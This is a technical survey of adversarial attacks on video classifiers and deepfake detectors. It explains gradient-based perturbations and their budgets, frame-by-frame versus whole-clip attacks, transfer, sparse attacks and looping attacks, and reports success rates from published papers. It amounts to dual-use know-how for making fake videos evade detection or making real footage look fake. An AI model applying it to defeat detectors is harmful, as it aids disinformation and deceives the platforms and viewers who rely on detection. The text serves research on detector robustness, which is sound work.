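# Temporal adversarial attacks on video classifiers and deepfake detectors

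## How video deepfake detectors work and what an adversarial attack is

An adversarial attack on a video classifier is a small, deliberate change to a video's pixels that makes the classifier give the wrong label, while a person watching notices little or nothing. Deepfake detectors are video classifiers with two labels, real and fake. They are targets because someone who posts a fake usually wants it to be labeled real. Most of the theory of such attacks comes from work on still images. In a video, the change can also vary from frame to frame, repeat, or follow the motion of the scene. The altered video usually passes through a codec (the program that compresses and decompresses video, such as H.264) before a classifier receives it.

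The word "deepfake" covers both face swaps and fully generated video. In a face swap, software replaces or re-animates a face inside real footage, so the background and camera motion are genuine. FaceForensics++, a widely used dataset, contains 1,000 source videos and the output of four such methods. In fully generated video, a model renders every pixel from a written prompt. *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,800 generated clips of invented politicians and 2,632 real clips. The border between synthetic and real pixels can give away a face swap, but fully generated video has no such border.

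### One clip through a detector

When someone uploads a face-swap video, the platform receives a compressed file that stores most frames only as changes to the previous frame. The platform decodes this file into full frames with pixel values from 0 to 255. The detector takes a small sample of these frames, and a face finder locates the face in each one and crops it with some margin. The crops then go to the neural network. *Evaluating Robustness of Sequence-based Deepfake Detector Models by Adversarial Perturbation* (Shahriyar and Wright, 2022) describes these detection steps.

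A clip is the short run of frames that the network takes as one input, often 8 to 32 of them. Gu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection*, use 16 consecutive frames, or about two thirds of a second at 25 frames per second. According to *Deepfake Detection* (2023), video models trained on 16 or 32 frames tend to outperform those trained on 8. If the face finder places its crop box slightly differently in each frame, the face jitters inside the crop, and the network may learn the jitter instead of the forgery. Gu and colleagues therefore keep the box where it was in the first frame.

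The network turns the clip x into a list of numbers, its features e(x), and a final layer combines them into one score, commonly s(x) = w·e(x) + b, where w and b are learned weights. A higher score means "more likely fake", and the detector flags the clip when s(x) reaches a threshold τ, which the operator sets based on how many false alarms are tolerable. An attack succeeds if it moves the score across τ.

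### Frame-level and clip-level detectors

A frame-level detector scores frames separately and combines the scores or features, typically by averaging. Shuffling the frames would leave an average unchanged. The detector relies on traces within single images, and the survey *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) lists inconsistent texture, blending errors, faults along the edge of the face and mismatched lighting. *FakeI2V-Bench* (2026) reports that 10 of 12 detectors built for still images did worse on frames of fake video than on fake images, and that the best reached an AUC (a measure of ranking, explained below) of only 71.78%, where guessing scores 50%. Motion blur, changes of resolution and encoding account for much of the loss. The benchmark tested the image detectors as they were, so its results are little evidence of how well frame-level detectors trained on video perform.

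A clip-level detector uses features that depend on the order of the frames or the relations between them. Three architectures dominate, and Gu and colleagues sort the nine detectors they examine into these three types.

A recurrent detector summarises each frame with an image network and passes the summaries, in order, to a unit that retains information from earlier ones. In Conv-LSTM, an early example that Shahriyar and Wright attack, each summary has 2,048 numbers. The detector compares frames over time only through these summaries. A 3D-convolutional detector instead slides small filters over height, width and time together, so it directly compares neighbouring pixels in neighbouring frames. *Spatio-temporal Features for Generalized Detection of Deepfake Videos* (2020) favours this design, arguing that it captures local disruptions between frames that recurrent models are insensitive to.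 Transformers cut the frames into patches and use attention, a learned weighting, to relate patches across space and time.

Making a face that stays consistent for several seconds is harder than making one convincing image, and small errors tend to differ from frame to frame. *Beyond Spatial Frequency* (2025) describes a fine fluctuation around the eyes in fake videos that real ones lack. In that paper, a simple classifier given only the frequencies at which each pixel varies over time beat a recurrent detector. It did even better when restricted to one part of the face, though the best part depended on the forgery method. *Generalizing Deepfake Video Detection with Plug-and-Play* (2024) identifies another trace common to different forgeries, "Facial Feature Drift", and imitates it for training by warping each frame and blending the result with the original.

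Clip-level detectors use spatial as well as temporal evidence. The same paper warns that spatiotemporal models often rely heavily on one type of artefact and ignore the other. *AltFreezing for More General Video Face Forgery Detection* (2023) addresses this by alternately freezing the spatial and temporal weights of a 3D-convolutional network during training. The resulting model was better at finding temporal artefacts than a network designed to detect only those, which suggests that the two kinds of evidence are hard to separate. An attacker may therefore be able to defeat a clip-level detector without altering the temporal cues it uses.

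The advantage of clip-level detectors is not firmly established. Shahriyar and Wright list accuracies on FaceForensics++ of 93.71% to 100% for three sequence-based detectors and 81.61% to 96.71% for three others, but each figure comes from the paper that introduced the detector. When they trained two sequence-based models themselves, they got 81.3% and 84.5%.

### The perturbation and its budget

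Write a clip of T frames as x. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, which has one part δ_t for each frame t, and the detector receives x + δ. The budget ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel in any frame:

|δ_t(i)| ≤ ε for every frame t and every pixel value i.

This report gives ε in gray levels, which are steps on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Many papers rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1, where one gray level is 1/255. Since stored pixels are whole numbers, one gray level is the smallest change that can be saved. In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) first computed perturbations so small that saving the picture as an uncompressed file erased them, so they had to redo the attack in whole gray levels.

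The budget is a crude proxy for visibility in video because it limits the change to each pixel in each frame but doesn't limit how δ changes between frames. A faint fixed pattern and a pattern that reverses sign 25 times a second can have the same ε, though a viewer might notice only one of them.

Why such small changes matter at all is easiest to see in a linear model, the case that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked through. Let the score be a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by ε·m·n. No single change is large, but n is. One colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and a clip of 16 such frames about 2.4 million. (More frames do not automatically make the attack stronger. A detector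 that averages over 16 frames gives each a sixteenth of the weight, and the two factors cancel.)

### FGSM and PGD

Real detectors are not linear, but their gradients can play the part of the weights. Let L(x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the correct label y. Its gradient ∇ₓL tells, for each pixel, whether raising that pixel would raise the loss, and how steeply. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues keeps only the direction and moves every pixel by the whole budget at once:

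x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

It needs one gradient computation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that it was designed for speed and does not find the smallest change that works.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵏ, y)) ).

Here k is the step number, and Π is the projection, which returns any pixel that has changed by more than ε to the nearest allowed value. With a budget of ε = 2, a pixel that started at 100 cannot exceed 102, no matter how many steps increase it.

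Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They restarted it up to 100,000 times from random points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients would do much better. They tested only two sets of very small still images, so applying the conjecture to video is an extrapolation. An altered clip that fools the model may also exist within the budget even when PGD fails to find one, so measured robustness is best read as an upper limit.

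### What the attacker knows

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model fully and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs, either the scores or, in the harder case, only the labels. An attacker can still estimate a gradient from many queries, and NIST notes that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000.

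A transfer attack requires no queries to the target model. The attacker trains a substitute model and computes the perturbation on it, relying on the tendency of different models to make the same mistakes. Carlini and Farid trained a substitute on a million images. Its error rate was about three times that of the image detector they were attacking, but perturbations computed on it still reduced the detector's AUC from about 0.95 to 0.22. With full access to the detector, they reduced its AUC to 0.0005 by changing only the lowest bit of the pixels.

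An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes the defender as specifying the defence completely before the attacker acts. Testing a defence only against FGSM or an unmodified PGD is therefore not an adaptive evaluation. Adaptive attacks have become the accepted test, but they are hard to carry out properly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose own evaluations had attempted adaptive attacks, and no single strategy worked against all of them.

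Attackers also differ in their goals. Evasion makes a detector pass a fake as real, while framing makes it flag real footage as fake, which helps anyone the footage embarrasses. Cakiroglu and colleagues connect framing with the "liar's dividend", which is how easily people can dismiss true recordings once fakes are common. Carlini and Farid found framing harder than evasion for the image detector they tested. Changing 1% of the pixels was enough to make half the fakes pass as real, but getting half the real images flagged as fake required changing just under 7%. That gap may not hold for video, and most published tests of deepfake detectors measure only evasion.

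### Measuring success and failure

At a given threshold, a detector's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of fakes it flags, and its false-positive rate, or false-alarm rate, is the share of real clips it flags. Researchers commonly fix the false-positive rate, often at 5%, and report the TPR. AUC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against the false-positive rate, does not depend on a chosen threshold. It equals the chance that a random fake scores above a random real clip. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and a value near 0 means the attack has reversed the ranking.

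A detector can have a high AUC and still catch no fakes at its operating threshold. For example, it might score 90 of 100 real clips at 0.20, the other ten, perhaps badly lit, at 0.90, 0.91 and so on up to 0.99, and every fake at 0.80. Each fake then outranks 90 of the 100 real clips, so the AUC is 0.90. But to flag no more than five real clips, the operator must set τ at 0.95, and the detector then misses every fake.

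If the fakes instead score 0.955, the detector catches every one, with an AUC of 0.96. An attack that lowers each fake's score by 0.01 brings them all below the detection threshold, so the TPR falls to zero, while the AUC falls only to 0.95. The attacker doesn't have to make the fakes look more real than real footage to evade detection.

Detectors that have been tested show milder versions of this. On CivicBench, before any attack, the published detector with the highest AUC (0.781) flagged only 36.4% of the fakes when its threshold was reset on the new footage to give 5% false alarms. With the thresholds fixed in training, the published detectors flagged 10.6% to 15.1% of real political clips instead of the intended 5%. Carlini and Farid remark that even 5% is high where fakes are rare. If 10 of 10,000 uploads are fake, a 5% rate produces about 500 false alarms and at most 10 correct flags.

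The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that end up with the label the attacker wants, but papers differ in which inputs they count. Shahriyar and Wright measure the share of a video's frames that the model classifies as real after the attack, while others count clips. Cakiroglu and colleagues attack only fakes that the detector had already flagged, then multiply the share that stay flagged by the original TPR to get the share of all fakes still flagged after the attack. For their own detector, that is 0.858 × 0.779, or 0.668, at 2 gray levels. The original TPR matters because a detector that misses most fakes even without an attack can have a low attack success rate and still be of little use.

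### Who controls what

An attacker controls the pixels of an uploaded clip and can alter them after the platform has fixed its detector. They can test many versions offline against a substitute detector and post the one that does best. If the platform publicly labels the clips it flags, each upload also serves as a query. The defender has the harder task, since the detector must label every clip within the budget correctly and the attacker needs only one that crosses τ.

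The platform controls how the video is processed between upload and scoring. It re-encodes and resizes the video, which removes some perturbations but leaves others effective. It also chooses which frames to sample and where to crop. An attacker who doesn't know which 16 frames will reach the network has to perturb many more, and a pattern that depends on exact timing may not line up with the sampled frames.

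It is unclear how many real attackers use optimisation. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 inputs that the detector had marked uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images without optimising anything. White-box results describe the worst case, which is NIST's reason for studying them.

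## Frame-by-frame attacks and attacks computed over a whole clip

In a clip of T frames, each H pixels high and W pixels wide, the perturbation δ_t to frame t has H×W×3 values, one for each colour of each pixel. For a clip of 16 frames of 224 by 224 pixels, the attacker chooses 2,408,448 values in total.

Attacks on video differ in how they compute the perturbation and in how they allow it to vary over time. "Frame-by-frame" and "whole-clip" describe the computation, while "constant" and "flickering" describe the variation over time. A whole-clip attack can be made to produce a constant perturbation, and a frame-by-frame attack will produce one if nothing in the scene moves, because it solves the same problem in every frame.

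### Two ways to compute a perturbation

A frame-by-frame attack solves T separate problems. Let g be a network that scores one frame. For each t, the attacker looks for the δ_t that maximises

L(g(x_t + δ_t), y), with |δ_t(i)| ≤ ε.

Only x_t enters the computation. Replacing every other frame in the clip would leave δ_t as it was.

A whole-clip attack solves a single problem, using the score f that the detector gives the whole clip. It looks for the δ_1, …, δ_T that together maximise

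L(f(x_1 + δ_1, …, x_T + δ_T), y), with the same budget.

*Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers* (2018) describes the one-step version. The gradient of the clip's loss has one part for each frame, and the attack changes all frames at once, moving each by ε in the direction of the sign of its own part. In a clip-level detector, the gradient for frame t also depends on the contents of the other frames, so the attack differs from applying FGSM to each frame separately, although the formula looks similar.

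Frame-by-frame and whole-clip attacks are identical against one common design, a frame-level detector that averages its frame scores, so that s(x) = (g(x_1) + … + g(x_T))/T. The gradient of s with respect to frame t is ∇g(x_t)/T, which does not depend on the other frames. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so the factor 1/T has no effect. Each method therefore gives the same perturbation whether it attacks frames separately or the whole clip, provided PGD starts from the same point and runs for the same number of steps. Against such a detector, an attacker with a per-pixel budget gains nothing by optimising over the clip.

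Against a clip-level model, the two kinds of attack produce different perturbations. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, Li, Song and colleagues (2018) measured this difference by attacking C3D, a 3D-convolutional network that recognises human actions from 16 frames. They shifted the start of the clip one frame at a time, so that the same frame appeared at each of the 16 positions, and computed a new perturbation for each shift. The average correlation between the perturbations of one frame at two different positions was between 0.17 and 0.47. A frame-by-frame attack without random starts would have given a correlation of 1 every time, since the frame itself hadn't changed. Because the perturbations depended on position, the attack succeeded less often when the classifier began its clip at a different frame from the one the attackers had assumed.

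### The classes and their constraints

For each class, the table lists the defining constraint beyond the budget ε and the number of free values that constraint leaves in a clip of 16 frames of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Class | Constraint | Free values |
|---|---|---|
| Independent per frame | δ_t depends on x_t alone | 2,408,448, in 16 separate problems of 150,528 |
| Jointly optimised | none | 2,408,448 |
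| Constant over time | δ_1 = δ_2 = … = δ_T | 150,528 |
| Sparse in time | δ_t = 0 except in K frames | K × 150,528 (602,112 for K = 4) |
| Coherent at fixed pixels | the change at a pixel stays close to the change at that pixel one frame earlier | 2,408,448, with limits on how neighbouring frames differ |
| Coherent along motion | the change at a point of the scene stays close to the change at that point one frame earlier | as above, or 150,528 if one frame's pattern is carried through the clip |
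| Flickering | δ_t is a single colour offset, the same at every pixel | 48 |

*FeatureFool* (2025) uses a constant perturbation, copying one map onto every frame so that the classifier's frame sampling cannot miss the altered frames. *Can Tainted Pixels Expose Deepfake Videos?* (2026) uses a nearly constant perturbation to protect footage before publication. It repeats one pattern in the blue channel only and strengthens it slightly where the picture moves fast.

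Sparse attacks can fix the altered frames in advance or let the optimisation choose them. *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* (Wei, Zhu and Su, 2018) lets the optimisation choose by penalising ‖δ_1‖₂ + … + ‖δ_T‖₂, where ‖δ_t‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squared changes in frame t. Unlike the gradient of a penalty on squared sizes, the gradient of this penalty does not weaken as a frame's perturbation shrinks, so many frames end up with perturbations at or near zero.

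Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020) introduced the flickering class of attacks in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*. They add one red, one green and one blue offset to each frame, which gives 3T values for a clip of T frames. A viewer may take the result for a change in the lighting. They also penalise roughness, using the squared differences between consecutive frames' offsets and the squared changes in those differences. Applying the same penalty to a full perturbation, instead of to an offset, would make the perturbation coherent over time at each fixed pixel position.

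Coherence along motion requires optical flow, an estimate of how far each point in the picture moves between two frames. *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight* (2024) is also a protective method, which tries to make face detectors fail so that nobody can turn the footage into a deepfake. It computes a perturbation for one frame and uses the flow to carry it to neighbouring frames, but errors in the flow estimates leave artefacts in the carried pattern. *ReToMe-VA* (2024) uses flow to measure smoothness by warping each attacked frame onto the next and averaging the squared pixel error. That average also includes flow errors from the original video, so applying the measure to the perturbation δ alone would give a cleaner measure of its coherence.

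Suppose a face moves three pixels to the right in each frame. A perturbation fixed at one position in the frame slides across the skin, while one that follows the motion stays on the same cheek. A deepfake detector receives only the face crop. If the crop is re-centred on the face in every frame, the perturbation that follows the motion stays nearly constant inside the crop, and the fixed one drifts. If the crop stays where it was in the first frame, the reverse happens. An attacker who wants a perturbation to stay steady in the detector's input therefore has to know or guess how the detector crops.

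All of these constraints concern time. *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification* (2022) also describes attacks that restrict the perturbation in space, to a random patch or the border of the frame. An attacker can combine these spatial limits with most rows of the table.

The joint attack also allows constant and flickering perturbations, so with the same budget, the best joint perturbation is at least as strong as either of them on the clip and model for which the attacker computed it. But PGD may not find the best one when it has 2.4 million values to optimise, and the advantage may vanish on another model or after the platform re-encodes the file. The simpler perturbations also have advantages over joint ones. An attacker can use a constant perturbation without knowing where the clip begins, and Pony and colleagues could produce their kind of flickering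 pattern, which has 48 values, with a coloured lamp in the room.

### What averaging and differencing do to a pattern

With a budget of 4 gray levels, a constant perturbation adds 4 to a given pixel in every frame. A random-sign perturbation adds or subtracts 4 with equal probability in each frame, and an alternating one changes the pixel by +4, −4, +4, −4 over four frames. All three use the full budget in every frame, and nobody could tell from a single frame which one was used.

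The table shows the results of two simple operations on the frames. One averages the four frames, as a noise filter might. The other subtracts each frame from the next, which is the simplest way to look for flicker. Where the result is random, the table gives its root mean square, a measure of its typical size.

| Pattern over time | After averaging four frames | After subtracting consecutive frames |
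|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4 | 0 |
| Random signs | about 2 | about 5.7 |
| Alternating | 0 | 8 |

The middle row comes from two calculations. Averaging n independent values with random signs divides their typical size by √n, so the average of four values of ±4 has a typical size of 4/√4, or 2. The difference between two such values is 0 half the time and ±8 the other half, so its root mean square is √(64/2), or about 5.7.

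The trade-off between the columns is exact. If a pixel changes by a in one frame and by b in the next, then

((a + b)/2)² + ((a − b)/2)² = (a² + b²)/2.

When both changes use the full budget of 4, the right-hand side is always 16. A stronger perturbation in the average of the two frames therefore means a weaker one in their difference, so no pattern can maximize both.

A linear detector also shows, from the attacker's side, that no single time pattern is best against every detector. The best attack follows the signs of the detector's weights, so the perturbation is constant if the weights keep their signs from frame to frame and alternates if they flip. For any pattern of signs, there is a linear detector against which that pattern is the best possible attack and another against which it has no effect.

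The filters of a 3D-convolutional detector can average neighbouring frames as well as compare them. A white-box attacker can use the gradient to choose the pattern, but an attacker who works from a substitute model has to assume that the target treats time in the same way. Operations across the picture matter too. If a detector subtracts each frame's mean colour, it removes a flickering perturbation completely, except at pixels already at black or white, but it doesn't affect a constant texture whose mean is zero.

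### Constant and changing perturbations on action classifiers

Li and colleagues tested how much less effective an attack is when the perturbation stays the same in every frame. They trained a generator to produce, in advance, one perturbation that would hide a chosen action in any video while leaving other actions correctly labelled. One version of the perturbation changed over 16 frames and had to work from any starting frame, and the other repeated a single frame 16 times.

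On UCF-101, a set of web videos of actions, the constant version hid "applying lipstick" in 87.58% of cases and the changing version in about 84%. (The paper swaps two of its figures in one place, but the results are close either way.) On Jester, a set of hand gestures, the results were also close for "sliding hand right", at 84.64% for the constant version and 85.14% for the changing one. For "shaking hand", the constant version did worse, at 70.92% against 79.03%.

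Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to the cues the classifier needs. It can recognize most actions in UCF-101 from appearance alone, and "sliding hand right" closely resembles "sliding two fingers right", so a small change can flip the label. No other gesture moves like a shaking hand, which makes that label harder to change. If the explanation holds for deepfake detectors, a constant perturbation should work well against those that rely mainly on texture and blending errors, and less well against those that depend on motion. That is an extrapolation from one network and three actions.

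Requiring the perturbation to work from any starting frame mattered more than whether it was constant or changed from frame to frame. A changing perturbation trained without that requirement hid "sliding hand right" only 52.42% of the time, averaged over the possible starting frames, well below the constant perturbation's rate.

In *Motion-Excited Sampler*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) compared patterns in the noise used to search for a perturbation. Their black-box attack estimates the gradient by adding noise to the video and observing how the score changes. They tried separate noise for each frame, one noise frame copied to all the others, and noise shaped by the scene's motion. Against I3D, another 3D-convolutional action classifier, the attack progressed fastest with the motion-shaped noise.

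This is weaker support for perturbations that follow motion than it may seem. The method doesn't move a noise pattern along with the scene. It groups pixels that move alike into blocks and gives each block a single noise value, so some of the gain may come from the grouping rather than the motion. Motion also influences only the directions that the attack tries, and the only constraint on the final perturbation is the budget.

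### Frame-by-frame attacks on deepfake detectors

In 2022 it was an open question whether attacks designed for still images would work on deepfake detectors with a memory. Shahriyar and Wright tested two such detectors, Conv-LSTM and FacenetLSTM. Both use an LSTM, a recurrent unit with a learned memory, and classify every frame. The attacks were FGSM and the slower Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a change that has a small sum of squares but still flips the label.

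| Detector attacked | White-box, FGSM | White-box, Carlini–Wagner | Transfer, FGSM | Transfer, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-LSTM | 72.31% | 99.72% | 21.73% | 63.82% |
| FacenetLSTM | 68.23% | 98.83% | 33.89% | 67.14% |

The percentages are shares of frames, not videos. In the transfer columns, each detector served as the substitute for the other. The stronger attack also transferred far better.

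The size of the perturbations is uncertain. Shahriyar and Wright state an FGSM budget of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 gray levels, but they report that the largest change per frame averages about 0.06, or 15 to 16 gray levels. One FGSM step with that budget cannot produce a change that large. They note that their distortion is higher than in the 2021 attacks of Hussain and colleagues on other deepfake detectors, and they attribute the difference to the need to fool the LSTM as well as the image network. The mismatch in the figures makes that explanation doubtful. They did not test whether the perturbations survive compression.

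The paper describes its approach as "somewhat naive" because it does not optimise jointly over several frames. Its attacks, borrowed from still images, defeated both models, which is good evidence that reading frames in sequence doesn't make a detector safe. But the experiment included no whole-clip attack for comparison, so the results are no evidence that an attacker needs to exploit time. Both detectors read the video through an image network, and corrupting that network's output may have been enough to fool them. Later work provided evidence that clip-level detectors depend on temporal patterns that an attacker could alter. For example, the nine detectors tested by Gu and colleagues lost AUC when some temporal frequencies were suppressed.

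*Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection*, by Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues, examined transfer more closely a year before Shahriyar and Wright. The researchers attacked four frame-level detectors from the top three entries in the DeepFake Detection Challenge, a public competition. The winning team had remarked that nothing beyond scoring single frames improved its result on the public leaderboard.

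Neekhara and colleagues attacked 100 fake and 100 real videos frame by frame, and counted an attack as successful if it flipped the label of the whole video. Their success rates therefore combine fake videos classified as real and real videos classified as fake. With full access to a detector, the attack succeeded on every video. The same perturbations succeeded against the other three detectors between 12% and 94% of the time, depending on which detector they were made for and which they were tested on. The highest rate came from two detectors that shared an architecture.

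Differences in preprocessing caused much of the difficulty in transferring an attack between detectors. The detectors used different face finders and resized the crops differently, so a perturbation aligned with one detector's crop was slightly displaced in another's. When Neekhara and colleagues optimised the perturbation to survive random shifts, rescaling and noise, transfer rates rose to between 33.5% and 99%, but the average distortion also increased from about 2 to 3.4 gray levels.

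They also computed a single perturbation to use on every frame of every video with the same label. It transferred 20% to 94.5% of the time, with a budget of 40 gray levels, at which the pattern becomes easier to see. The large budget doesn't show that a perturbation must be larger to stay constant over time, because this one also had to work on videos the attacker had never seen, which is much harder than working on all 16 frames of one clip.

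### The hard case: a gradient that passes through memory

An attack on a recurrent detector can be difficult to classify as frame-by-frame or whole-clip. The detector keeps a state h_t = φ(h_(t−1), x_t), which it updates from the previous state and the current frame x_t. If the attacker perturbs frame t using only the detector's output for that frame, the attack proceeds one frame at a time, but the gradient still depends on h_(t−1), which carries information from earlier frames.

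Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) showed in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* how to compute the gradients needed to attack a recurrent network. They unfold the network, writing each state in terms of the previous one until no loop remains, and then apply the chain rule. This gives the effect of every input step on every output step. An output can depend on the current and earlier frames but never on later ones.

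Write L_j for the loss on the verdict at frame j, and let the clip's loss be the sum of these. The gradient for frame t is then

∂L/∂x_t = ∂L_t/∂x_t + (the sum of ∂L_j/∂x_t over all later frames j).

A whole-clip attack uses every term. An attack computed only from the current verdict keeps the first term and ignores the effect of δ_t on later verdicts. If the attacker also clears the memory before each frame, h_(t−1) carries no information and the attack is strictly frame-by-frame.

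With the memory left running, the attack falls between the two types. The perturbation δ_t depends on earlier frames, so the attack isn't strictly frame-by-frame, but it doesn't depend on later frames, so it isn't a whole-clip attack either. Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020) deliberately built an attack of this kind in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*. It computes each step's perturbation from the current input and state, without any future input, which would allow an attacker to alter a live signal. They point out that each perturbation depends on the earlier ones, because those have already changed the state. They tested the attack on simple waves, handwritten digits, activity recognition and film reviews, but not on video detectors.

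Shahriyar and Wright send the gradient back from a frame's verdict, through the LSTM and the image network, to that frame. They don't specify whether the LSTM still holds its memory of earlier frames at that point, so their attack is either strictly frame-by-frame or of the intermediate sort. In neither case does it adjust one frame for the sake of the others. (The ambiguity arises only because their detectors give a verdict for every frame. If a recurrent detector gives one verdict at the end of the clip, its gradient for any frame has to pass through the memory of all the frames after it, and an attack that uses that gradient is a whole-clip attack.)

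Wei and colleagues have some evidence on whether the memory matters in practice. They attacked action classifiers that combined the features of single frames in different ways. One used an LSTM, one a GRU (a simpler unit of the same kind), one a basic recurrent layer, and one averaged over the frames and so had no memory. Perturbations computed on the averaging model fooled the LSTM model on 96.8% of videos and the GRU model on 95.2%, so these attacks hardly needed a gradient through the memory.

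Perturbations computed on the LSTM model fooled the averaging model on 76.8% of videos, compared with 87.3% for perturbations computed on the averaging model itself. This gap suggests that the LSTM perturbations were partly tuned to that model's memory. Their timing suggests the same. When the optimisation could alter any frame, it put most of the perturbation on early ones, even without a penalty favouring sparsity, as one would expect if the memory carries their effect forward. But in the transfer tests Wei and colleagues altered only the first 20 of 40 frames, which puts any attack on an averaging model at a disadvantage. The classifiers also appear to have shared the same image network, which makes transfer easier. A cleaner test would attack one recurrent detector in three ways at the same perturbation budget: with the memory cleared, with it running, and with the full gradient over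 the clip.

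## How attacks exploit models that read several frames together

A clip-level model carries information from one frame to another, so an attacker who changes one frame can alter how the model processes the others. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers found several ways to exploit this, nearly all against networks that recognise human actions. Two papers from 2025 extend the work to large pretrained video models and to searches guided by reinforcement learning.

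### A few altered frames and a long memory

The sparse attack that Wei and colleagues published in 2018 asks how few frames an attacker has to alter. It looks for the δ that minimises

λ · (‖δ_1‖₂ + … + ‖δ_T‖₂) − log(1 − p_y(x + δ)).

Here p_y is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so the second term falls as the model becomes less confident in that label. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty on the perturbation. The sum in brackets is the l2,1 norm, which favours sparsity. Suppose a perturbation of size 4 in one frame does the same harm as perturbations of size 2 in each of two frames. A penalty on squared sizes is 16 for the single frame and 8 for the pair, which favours spreading the perturbation. The l2,1 norm is 4 in both cases, so if one frame is even slightly more useful to perturb than the other, putting the whole perturbation in that frame improves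 the objective.

The targets were action classifiers that pass each of 40 frames through an image network and then through a recurrent unit, which gives a label after every frame. In a second version of the attack, Wei and colleagues left the choice of frames out of the optimisation and allowed changes only in the first few. They measured how often the model mislabelled videos from UCF-101:

| Frames altered, out of 40 | Videos misclassified | Mean change per pixel |
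|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

The paper gives no unit for the last column, but gray levels are the only plausible one. The attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change each pixel, so it partly makes up for changing fewer frames by changing them more strongly.

The recurrent unit's memory explains how clean frames can get wrong labels. Take a memory that holds a single number, h_t = a·h_(t−1) + x_t, with a = 0.9. Raising x_1 by d raises h_1 by d, h_2 by 0.9d and h_20 by about 0.14d. Over 40 frames these effects add up to nearly 10d, while the same change to frame 40 affects only h_40 and adds just d. If the model averages a verdict from every frame, the attacker should therefore alter early frames. If it gives one verdict at the end, the order reverses, because only about 0.016d of the change to frame 1 is left by then.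 (A real LSTM learns how much to forget and varies it with the input, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.)

When Wei and colleagues altered the first eight frames, the model kept mislabelling clean frames long after the perturbation ended. The effect can fade, since in one of their four examples the model labelled the last four frames correctly again. They also conclude that a longer memory makes a model easier to attack, because their white-box attack fooled the LSTM and GRU models on every video and the basic recurrent model on 95.2%. A gap of under five points on one dataset is weak evidence for that conclusion.

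Altering fewer frames also saves computation. One optimisation step took 2.85 seconds for 40 frames, 1.37 seconds for 20 and under 0.1 seconds for one.

### When the attacker does not know where the clip begins

In the experiments above, the attacker knows which frame comes first. A classifier processing a live stream usually slides a window along it, and the attacker can't tell where each window starts. Li and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the model fully and either intercepts the stream or has planted malware on the device. This attacker has no time to compute a new perturbation for every clip, so Li and colleagues looped their 16 prepared perturbation frames.

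The repeated perturbation has to work wherever the window falls. Write roll(p, o) for the pattern p shifted by o frames, with the frames that drop off one end returning at the other. Their generator learns a p that minimises, over all 16 shifts,

λ · Σ −log(1 − Q(x + roll(p, o))) + Σ −log Q(x + roll(p, o)),

where Q is the probability of the correct label. The first sum runs over clips of the action that the attacker wants to hide and the second over clips of every other action, which should keep their labels so that nobody notices a fault. With a budget of 10 gray levels, a perturbation trained without the second sum hid "applying lipstick" in 84.01% of cases but left only 45.2% of other clips correctly labelled. Adding the second sum raised that share to 88.03% and hid the lipstick about as often.

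Training the perturbation on every shift barely reduced its success rate. It hid the action in about 84% of clips on average over all 16 alignments. A perturbation trained for one fixed alignment hid the action in 84.49% of clips when the alignment was right, but in only 68.26% on average over all 16. Its success rate fell as the offset grew and then rose again towards 15 frames, because a repeating 16-frame pattern that is 15 frames late is only one frame early.

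If an attacker doesn't know the start, the average effect of a repeating pattern on a linear detector depends only on the pattern's mean over time. Suppose the pattern p, when aligned, changes the score by w_1·p_1 + … + w_T·p_T, where w_t holds the detector's weights for frame t. Across all T shifts, each frame of the pattern is multiplied by each set of weights equally often, so the effects of variation around the mean cancel. The best perturbation for an unknown start is therefore constant over time. If the weights at each pixel add up to zero over time, as they do in a detector that only compares frames, no repeating pattern has any effect on average.

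A changing pattern can work better than a constant one only because real networks aren't linear. A unit that responds to the size of a change between frames, whatever its sign, reacts the same way to an alternating pattern and to that pattern shifted by one frame. This fits the perturbations the generator produced, whose 16 frames looked much alike for UCF-101 but changed visibly over time for the hand gestures of Jester.

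### Flickering attacks

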